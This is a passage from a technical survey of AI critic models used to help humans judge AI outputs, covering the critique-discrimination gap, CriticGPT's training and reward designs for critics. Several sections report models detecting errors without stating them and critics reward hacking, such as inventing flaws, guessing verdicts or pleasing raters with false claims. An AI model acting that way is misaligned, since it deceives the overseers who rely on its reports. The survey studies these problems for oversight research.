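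Selection improved when a human could look at eight critiques of each summary and go by the most serious, but it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. Choosing among more answers did not clearly help. Selection by critiques worked better with four candidate answers than with two, but possibly worse with eight than with four, though the results are noisy. One possible explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critic cannot state, and selection by critiques favours such an answer.

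The positive gap on summaries may be misleading for two reasons. First, people supplied the ground truth, and the project's own experiments showed that people overlook flaws. Second, the discriminator may have used clues unrelated to any flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could have recognised a labeler's writing style and learned that this labeler's summaries tend to attract criticism. Such a clue would raise *D* without helping a critic identify a flaw.

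### How checking can put the critic ahead

A negative CD gap arises because *C*, unlike *D*, includes a checker that throws out invalid critiques. The checker is a human or, on the artificial tasks, a program that knows the right answer. The critic can guess and have its bad guesses removed, so a negative gap need not mean that a model can explain flaws it cannot detect.

Take the 60% model again and suppose its verdicts are no better than coin flips, so *D* is 60%. Suppose too that its critiques name the real flaw in half of the wrong answers and that the checker rejects every false one. In a mixed pair, the critic exposes the wrong answer half of the time, and otherwise the choice is random. Selection by critiques therefore succeeds in 75% of mixed pairs:

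36% + 0.75 × 48% = 72%

The CD gap is 60 − 72 = −12 points, even though the model could not have said which of its critiques were true.

Guesses are especially likely to be right in reading comprehension. The paper's example has two questions with four options each, so only six corrections are possible. If one of the two answers is wrong, a critic guessing blindly picks the right correction a sixth of the time. From the same 60% starting point, blind guessing alone would raise *C* to 64%.

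Saunders and colleagues expect this effect to be small for very capable models, because checking a critique is easier than finding one. They also call it a genuine advantage of having a human involved, which seems fair, since a real judge would check critiques too. But a gap of zero does not prove that a model states every flaw it detects, because lucky guesses on some answers could offset unstated flaws in others.

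A stricter version of *C* replaces the human's rating with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is helpful. Saunders and colleagues suspected this version would fall below *D* on the tasks with negative gaps, but did not check. Even without a human, critiques could legitimately exceed *D*, because writing out an objection may help a model reach a better verdict.

### Knowledge that may not fit into words

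The most serious objection to relying on critics is that a model, like the experts Barnes and Christiano describe, may be right about a flaw but unable to explain it. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. A model's judgments may likewise rest on thousands of statistical clues, each too weak to convince anyone. If so, a critic could be completely honest and know as much as the discriminator, and the judge would still not learn what is wrong.

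Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach does not address bad outputs whose problem a model cannot put into words, which they say may be a core difficulty of alignment. They write that the CD gap, the gap between a model's ability to recognize flaws and its ability to explain them, "could remain large after much effort using assistance". They are unsure whether it closes completely even for something as explicit as checking a mathematical proof.

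Their results don't show how much of the gap comes from flaws the models can't put into words, rather than flaws they just don't mention. The 2022 models learned to critique by imitating human labelers, and the paper notes that they were unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Some of the unstated flaws may therefore have been easy to express but absent from the examples. Better training could teach a model to state those flaws, but not to express a judgment that has no verbal form.

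### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the comparison of *G*, *D* and *C*, so the size of the CD gap in current models is unknown. Several newer studies measure parts of it.

One approach is to check whether the reasons models give for correct verdicts are also correct. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of short answers in which one answer had a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. Each model picked the answer it judged better and explained its choice in a few sentences. Another model then examined 700 explanations of correct choices and found that 622 named the planted error. A human reviewer read the other 78 and accepted ten, bringing the total to 632, or about 90%.

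That is encouraging, but the task is easier than a critic's because the models had the correct answer beside the flawed one, and the differences between the two pointed to the error. On a subset that at least one model had got wrong, the rates ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were very small, and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 11% to 78%.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the critic's situation. It gives models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 one long solution at a time in medicine, science or mathematics, and asks them to judge whether it is flawed and identify the error. A grader then compares their description of the error with an expert's. The study scores verdicts with F1, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, but scores error descriptions as a percentage of the flawed solutions, so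 subtracting one from the other would not give a CD gap. Scoring the two separately is still an improvement on CriticBench, an older benchmark that *RealCritic* (2025) criticises for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict is right.

Models can also fail to state a flaw that they can state in other circumstances. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to review answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. A catch counted only if the model said that the standard had been replaced. Given only the texts of the old and new standards, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught 23 of 24 faulty answers. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, GPT-5.5 caught nine and Gemini caught one. The models raised no objection at all to most of the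 answers they missed.

In a follow-up, Shah and colleagues gave the models the option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 answers, so some of its earlier failures to report a conflict came from a reply format that had no place for one. The other models rarely or never used the option. The experiment can't show whether they accepted the record or detected the conflict and didn't report it.

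Other researchers look inside the model for signs of errors it does not state. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe ranked a random wrong solution as more suspect than a random right one about 95% of the time. The same figure for the model's stated confidence was 67%, and that confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

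Their selection experiment, which is close to how Saunders and colleagues measure *D*, weakens that conclusion. Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem gave a right one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than chance. Much of its signal probably reflects the difficulty of the problem, which doesn't help a critic.

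Some of the signal does concern the particular answer. Yuan and colleagues found higher error scores for wrong solutions than for right ones to the same problem, though with only 13 to 24 usable problems per model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that, early in a model's reasoning, internal activations separate right from wrong answers to the same question, although they add little across questions after controlling for difficulty. Neither result shows that the model could have described the error.

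*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can detect an error without stating it. When researchers planted mistakes in models' written reasoning, the models sometimes reached the correct final answer without mentioning a mistake. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations associated with this behaviour, and could control error detection by strengthening or weakening that direction. Correcting an error silently improves the answer, but a judge then has no stated criticism to check.

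During training, a critic can also learn to detect errors before it learns to describe them usefully. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic that had completed only the first of two training stages correctly detected an error, but its advice led the proposer to another wrong answer. After the second stage, the critic detected the same error and gave advice that led to a correct answer.

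## How critic models are trained

A critic learns to mention different things depending on where its training signal comes from. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to copy critiques that people had written, while McAleese and colleagues trained theirs using people's comparisons of critiques. Many critics built since 2025 learn instead from an outcome that a program or a second model can check, such as whether a corrected program passes its tests. All of these signals can also reward critiques that would not help a judge.

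### Copying written critiques

Saunders and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to produce the text in a set of examples. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. A single model learned six jobs:

- answer the question
- say whether an answer contains a flaw
- write a critique of an answer
- say whether a critique is valid and helpful
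- improve an answer in light of a critique
- improve an answer without a critique

Labelers cannot rate a model's critiques until it has written some, so the researchers collected examples in rounds. Labelers first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labelers then judged, criticised and improved that model's summaries. A new model trained on this larger collection wrote critiques, and labelers marked each one as helpful or not. The summaries covered more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages.

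For the artificial tasks, a program generated 100,000 example answers, then 100,000 verdicts on a model's answers, and 50,000 critiques of the half of those answers that were wrong. The program catches every wrong digit because it can compare each answer with the correct sum. Labelers miss some flaws in summaries, and a model trained on their critiques learns to leave out the same flaws.

Later projects often train critics to copy a stronger model instead of people. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write critiques of mathematics solutions. They kept about 10,000 with correct verdicts and trained two 14-billion-parameter models on them. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when Qwen revised its solutions using the trained model's critiques, it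 got 15.0% right, compared with 14.4% without a critique.

Even the improvement in verdicts is less impressive than it looks. Since only about 14% of Qwen's solutions were right, a critic that rejected every solution in an unselected sample would score about 86%.

Tang and colleagues found that their critics often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning. The critics also tended to locate an error without explaining how to correct it. A judge doesn't need the correction, but faulty reasoning is a serious problem because the judge has to check the critic's reasoning.

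Copying is still a useful first stage. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes training a small critic to check answers about tables. When the researchers skipped copying and began with reinforcement learning, the model produced malformed output, such as the same formatting tag repeated over and over.

A critic model can also outperform the model whose critiques it was trained on. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to evaluate proposals for machine-learning experiments, using about 11,000 critiques written by Google's Gemini. This training raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 62.4%, compared with 54.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test. Reinforcement learning on another 15,500 proposals, labelled by running the experiments, raised its accuracy to 66.7%.

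### Planting bugs and comparing critiques

People can sometimes tell which of two critiques is better even when they could have written neither. CriticGPT's training relies on this. McAleese and colleagues kept the method close to the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT, but added a step at the beginning in which contractors damaged the code:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote for a user and edits it to introduce a subtle bug. The contractor also writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in code review.
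2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times. If it catches the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to plant a trickier one.
3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the damaged code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious and how good it is overall.
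4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
5. They use reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

When CriticGPT is in use, a search also generates several critiques and picks one partly by its reward-model score.

The requirement in the second step keeps the comparisons informative. If every model critique catches the bug, the rater has little basis for preferring one over another. If none does, the contractor's explanation still gives the reward model one good example. OpenAI did not enforce the requirement strictly, but the researchers found it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so some later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

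McAleese and colleagues could have collected ratings on ordinary ChatGPT code instead. They give four reasons for not relying on it:

- Many answers have no severe bug, so they teach a critic little about finding one.
- Raters may miss an important bug that every critique also misses.
- Raters may be unable to check a critique that makes an obscure claim.
- Style affects which critique people prefer.

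With a planted bug, the rater knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the person comparing the critiques inserted the bug themselves, so they can easily tell when a critique has caught it.

McAleese and colleagues also collected some comparisons on unmodified code, but raters agreed with each other less often on those. Critics trained only on such comparisons did far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4, rather than human raters, did the grading in this experiment. The researchers suspect that the disagreements produced a worse reward model.

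A critic trained on damaged code might learn to spot signs of editing instead of bugs. To check how easy this would be, the researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, but accuracy improved steadily with size, so a large critic might still use such signs.

### How much the training was worth

McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining to miss planted bugs as rarely as CriticGPT does. They extrapolated from critics of many sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies to planted bugs, which are also what the critic mostly trained on.

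The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, which OpenAI's raters had already found in ChatGPT's code. Without the search over critiques, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which had received more training. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. According to OpenAI's summary, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on natural bugs, but the paper's abstract gives the same figure for a comparison with human critiques.

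A critic trained on ratings learns to please raters. The planted bug limits this, since a rater will notice if a critique misses it. But a critique usually makes several claims, and the rater has to judge its other claims unaided. If a critique catches the planted bug and adds a false but plausible claim about an unfamiliar library, a rater who can't check the claim may reward the whole critique. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and that consistent errors in the labels could harm later training.

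### Letting models plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that bugs planted by people differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and suggest training a model to plant more realistic ones. *SPC* (2025) does something similar for mathematics, using a "sneaky generator" that rewrites a correct step in a solution as an incorrect one for the critic to catch.

To confirm that the new step is wrong, the researchers have another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This check requires no human labels, but it excludes any error that the model sometimes corrects. It could also mislabel a correct step as wrong if the model never reaches the right answer from it.

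Models may plant errors that are too easy to find. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that alternated between planting bugs and fixing them. With plain instructions, the planted bugs became superficial one-line changes that the model learned little from fixing. The project did not train critics, but a critic would also learn little from such bugs.

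OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can read a whole repository and run the code, which CriticGPT could not do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain why they train it separately from the automatic checks that reward OpenAI's code-writing models. False alarms matter less in those checks, which can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer for human developers has to infer what the developer intended, and developers lose trust in it when it raises false alarms.

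### Rewarding the right verdict

When developers already know which answers are right, they can train a critic without human raters. The simplest rule gives the critic a reward of 1 if its verdict on the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Other rules depend on what happens after the critique, or on the critique itself. The table applies three of these to invented critiques of the `n_lists` function, which has a bug: the *n* entries it returns are all the same list.

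| Critique and verdict | Reward for a right verdict | Reward if the revised code passes its tests | Reward if the verdict is right and a checker confirms the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All the entries are the same list." Verdict: wrong | 1 | Probably 1 | 1 |
| "Use `[[] for _ in range(n)]` instead." Verdict: wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The function crashes when *n* is 0." Verdict: wrong | 1 | Probably 0 | 0 |
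| "I see no problems." Verdict: right | 0 | Probably 0 | 0 |

Suppose a critic correctly judges a function to be flawed but claims that it crashes when *n* is 0, when it actually returns an empty list. A reward based only on the verdict still gives the critic full credit. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which covers models that check images, also points out that a model can earn a high reward by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

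*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that compare two responses pick the better one but give a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter model trained for this task. Right answers with flawed reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems. A model that guesses can pick the better of two responses half the time, but is unlikely to get the answer to a hard mathematics problem.

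These rates may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each critique by comparing it with one that a person had written, so a valid objection that the person had missed could count as flawed. *RealCritic* avoids this problem by having people assess the critiques directly. It used data from the older benchmark CriticBench and found that 81.3% of critiques had the right verdict, but nearly a third of those were low quality.

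Even so, rewarding verdicts can improve critiques. When Tang and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded only verdicts, Qwen's success rate after revision rose from 15.0% to 18.5%. The rate for their other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that started at about 49%, rose from 51.3% to 55.1%.

### Rewarding a successful revision

Another option is to show the critique to a model that revises the answer, and reward the critic if the revision is good. *RL4F* (2023) is an early example. It first trained a critic to imitate written critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that helped GPT-3 repair its own output, without changing GPT-3 itself.

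*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its critic analyzes a program, suggests improvements and gives a verdict. In the first stage, the model writes critiques with access to the results of running the code, and the researchers then train it to produce the same critiques without those results.

In the second stage, the critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and a fixed model revises the program once for each. The reward *R* is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The training then compares each reward with the group's average μ, and divides by the standard deviation σ:

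*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ

Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques with a positive *A* and less likely to write those with a negative one. If two of eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two critiques that led to passing revisions get an *A* of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and several of the newer critics use it.

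Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The table shows the results after one critique and revision, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| The same model, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
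| After both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The first stage taught the critic to prompt more changes, but the harmful changes nearly cancelled out the helpful ones. Most of the later improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs. With five rounds of critique and revision, the success rate reached 16.24%.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model that it had not trained with, on CodeContests, raising its success rate from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.36%) than from the trained critic (33.39%).

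Reinforcement learning made much less difference to the critic's verdicts. Their average F1 score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, and only to 69.1 in the second. This is unsurprising because the second-stage reward depends on the revision, not the verdict.

### Critics that object too little or too much

*Critique-RL* examines this weakness more closely, using school mathematics problems. The researchers tried three rewards based on revision. The first gives 1 if the revised answer is right. The second subtracts 1 from the first reward if the original answer was already right. The third gives 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right one right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

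The first two rewards produced critics that were too conservative and corrected few errors. The third made critics too aggressive, and they turned more right answers into wrong ones. None of the rewards taught the critic to judge both right and wrong answers well.

The third reward can encourage the critic to object to answers it thinks are probably right. Suppose the critic is 70% sure that an answer is right. If it objects, the reviser corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time. Under the first reward, an objection gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average and loses 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the critic should stay silent. Under the third, the loss shrinks to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07, which is less than the gain, so the critic should object.

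The second reward subtracts the original answer's score. That score is fixed before the critic writes anything, so both rewards are highest for the same critique of that answer.

*Critique-RL* trains the critic in two stages, starting with its verdicts. In stage one, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. In stage two, it gets 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage-one critic. On the MATH benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for Xie and colleagues' method. The critic's verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for theirs.

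In tests on a smaller model, skipping stage one reduced accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 47.6%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from stage two reduced it to 47.3% and cut verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%. The verdict training therefore helps people who rely on the critic's judgment more than it helps the reviser.

Tang and colleagues combine the two signals slightly differently. Their critic earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. When it rejects a wrong solution, the proposer writes several revisions, and the critic also earns a reward equal to the fraction of them that are correct. They began training with the verdict reward alone because generating the revisions takes a lot of compute.

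Adding the revision reward raised Qwen's AIME 2025 score from 18.5% to 21.2%. The stronger DeepSeek model's score rose from 55.1% to 56.3%, but its scores on two other problem sets fell slightly. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from learning to give correct verdicts.

### Helping the reviser without naming the flaw

A critic rewarded for successful revisions can earn the reward without stating what is wrong. In the table of invented critiques, the comment that only supplies a working line of code earns full marks, because the reviser can copy the line and pass the tests. But a judge doesn't learn from that comment why the original code fails, just as it wouldn't from a revision without comment.

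Critics tend to solve the problem themselves. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that one reasoning model often continued to the end of a solution and produced the correct answer, even though it was told to stop at the first wrong step. Tang and colleagues filtered out first-stage examples whose critiques risked giving away the solution. The *RealCritic* benchmark, which scores critiques by the corrections they lead to, needs special instructions and a later check to discourage models from solving the problem from scratch.

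Some results from Xie and colleagues fit this pattern too. Revisions made with their trained critic had an average similarity to the original code of 0.313, compared with 0.482 for the untrained critic. They interpret the lower score as a sign that the trained critic recommends major changes when a program needs them, but a critic that tells the reviser to start again would likely lower the score too. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals, though more of the revised programs passed overall.

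A revision reward also gives no credit for finding real flaws that the reviser can't fix. If every revision in a group fails, every critique gets the same score, and the critic learns nothing from finding the problem. A judge could still use such a critique to reject the answer.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for tasks without a checkable answer. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the reviser acts on the criticism, and the text improves in that respect. This should discourage vague advice to start again. But the critic learns what works for one reviser, and a human judge may need a different explanation.

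### Checking the critique itself

Developers can train a critic to write true critiques by having a second model check them during training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their critic, called a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

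They began with 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The first version of the verifier earned more the closer its score *s*′ was to the mathematicians' score *s*:

*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

The response also had to follow a set format. Shao and colleagues saw a serious weakness in this reward rule. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier can give it 0.5, invent a gap in the proof and still receive the full reward.

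They therefore asked mathematicians to rate the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. It examines whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplies the parts together:

*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

An analysis with the right score but an invented gap now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained on the meta-verifier's ratings, some of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. A proof-writing model trained with the resulting verifier scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where it could generate and check many attempts.

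Checking a critique is easier with an expert's critique to compare it to. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% when it compared each critique's main points with a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%.

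In their training, a wrong verdict earns nothing, a right one earns 1, and a right one whose main points match the human critique earns a bonus. The measure of matching has to penalize both points that the human did not make and points of the human's that the critic missed. If it measured only the share of the human's points that the critic covered, adding complaints could never lower the score. Wang and colleagues found that this simpler measure tended to encourage reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly.

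Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained another model to predict the reward on examples that have a verdict but no human critique. They kept updating this model during the critic's training because the critic's writing changes as it learns.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to proofs. Its meta-verifier rewards each analysis according to how well it agrees with an expert's. The finished system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. It scored 82.1 on a version of F1, well above GPT-5.5, but that score reflects both the training and the repeated checks.

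Rewarding a critic for matching human critiques has the same main weakness as imitation. A critic that finds a real flaw the expert overlooked gets no credit for it and may lose its bonus. A meta-verifier that examines the proof directly can accept such a flaw if it can recognise it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* also automates the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a perfect score. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if the verifier misses the same flaw in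 every analysis, the procedure can label the proof perfect and train the next verifier to accept that flaw.

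## Missed flaws, false alarms and how critics are scored

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that isn't there. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so a single score can hide a serious weakness.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the problem with two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains no errors but raises only two quibbles. The first is probably more useful, even though it is less accurate. To separate these qualities, the researchers asked raters about the known bug, the critique's overall quality and how concise it was. Raters also judged whether the critique was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a false alarm or a nitpick.

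CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` function shows why one overall grade isn't enough. The review gets credit for catching the security hole but loses some for nitpicking that the function opens files only for reading, when the user never asked to write to them.

Raters agreed much more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about its other qualities. That makes known bugs attractive for scoring, but a critic that misses the known bug and finds a different, equally serious one fails the test. It would get some credit for comprehensiveness, but raters judge that less consistently.

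Two standard measures of a critic are recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are true. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that the critic objects to. A critic with a low false-alarm rate can still have poor precision if very few of the answers it reviews are flawed.

### Why longer critiques catch more

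Suppose a program has one serious bug and a critic has five possible comments, with chances of 50%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 3% of describing the bug. Any comment that doesn't describe the bug is false. If the critic makes only the most likely comment, it catches the bug half the time. If it makes all five, it catches the bug 80% of the time, but on average 4.2 of the five comments are false, and its precision falls from 50% to 16%.

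McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. They spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet caught far fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT. They also reported far fewer false problems. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because the bugs were difficult and some of the libraries were unfamiliar.

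Reinforcement learning on its own made CriticGPT more cautious too. It learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which raised its precision but made it miss more. The researchers then added a search that produces longer critiques without accepting every extra comment. It works as follows:

1. The search forces the critic to start by quoting a passage from the answer, which it then has to comment on. It samples four versions.
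2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search removes the ending of each and forces the critic to quote another passage. It samples four continuations of each critique and again keeps the best two of the eight.
4. It repeats the third step until it has completed four rounds, which gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

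*r* + *λh*

Here *r* is the reward-model score, *h* is the number of highlighted passages, and *λ* is the length modifier. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward-model score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.4. With *λ* = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search chooses the short critique. With *λ* = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it chooses the long one. A long critique still needs a reasonable reward-model score, so the search won't choose it for length alone.

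McAleese and colleagues tried four values of *λ*, which produced critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. Raters tended to find the longer critiques more comprehensive and the shorter ones freer of false alarms and nitpicks. Developers can choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT averages four highlights.

The search worked less well without the critic's own training. When the researchers applied it to ChatGPT, using the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but were never as precise as CriticGPT's shortest ones.

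The curve doesn't show developers which point to choose. To find the best one for training, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting and train a model on each one, which was too expensive. They also say the rate of nitpicks and false alarms remained quite high even after the improvements.

### When flaws are rare

How much a judge can trust an objection depends partly on what share of the answers are flawed. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, a critic that catches 80% of the flawed ones and objects to 10% of the sound ones makes 80 justified objections and 90 unjustified ones. Only 47% of its 170 objections are justified.

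The table keeps the critic the same and changes only the number of flawed answers.

| Flawed answers per 1,000 | Justified objections | False alarms | Objections that are right | Flawed answers among those with no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

When one answer in 100 is flawed, more than nine out of ten objections are false alarms. To bring the share of correct objections back to 47%, the critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% without missing any more flaws. Catching more flaws would barely help, since even a critic that caught all ten flaws in 1,000 answers would be right in only 10 of 109 objections.

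After a critic objects, the odds that the answer is flawed equal the prior odds times the critic's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. For this critic, that ratio is 80% / 10% = 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99.

A test in which half of the answers are flawed therefore makes a critic's objections look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The calculation also overstates reliability because it counts any objection to a flawed answer as right, even when the critic gives a false reason.

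McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of such answers as severely. The critiques were a useful guide to where to look, but about three in four did not reveal a problem that serious.

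### FindTheFlaws

A fair test of a critic needs both sound and flawed answers, and experts who can identify the flaws. Recchia and colleagues built five such datasets for *FindTheFlaws*.

| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Long answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions | Experts, most of them with PhDs, who accepted or revised flawed drafts by GPT-4 |
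| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 planted them, and the researchers checked and corrected the results |
| Python650 | Competition programs, with arguments for and against each | GPT-4 planted bugs, and test cases confirmed them |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Mistakes that models made while arguing for each of two opposite answers |

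The researchers made several of the datasets deliberately hard. For the medical questions, they chose a set on which GPT-4 got 80% wrong. For the science questions, they asked the experts for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. Half of the programs contain bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice.

Getting reliable labels was also hard. Two clinicians answered each medical question and assessed GPT-4's reasoning, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of the scoring. In CELS, experts marked every sentence, and the scoring leaves out any they disagreed on. These exclusions make the labels more trustworthy but remove borderline cases that a critic would meet in practice.

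The table gives the best scores, as percentages, among the eight models in the published version of the study, all from 2025 or earlier. The F1 score for verdicts combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), with sound solutions counted as positives. The other columns show how often a model's description of an error matched the experts'.

| Task | Best model, verdict F1 | Best model, errors identified | Baseline, errors identified |
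|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 79.9 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 97.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Python650, right verdict for a wrong reason | – | 40.1 | 26.4 |
| CELS Law | 90.1 | 81.9 | 58.7 |
| CELS Lojban | 90.3 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| CELS Surgery | 93.6 | 81.9 | 84.6 |

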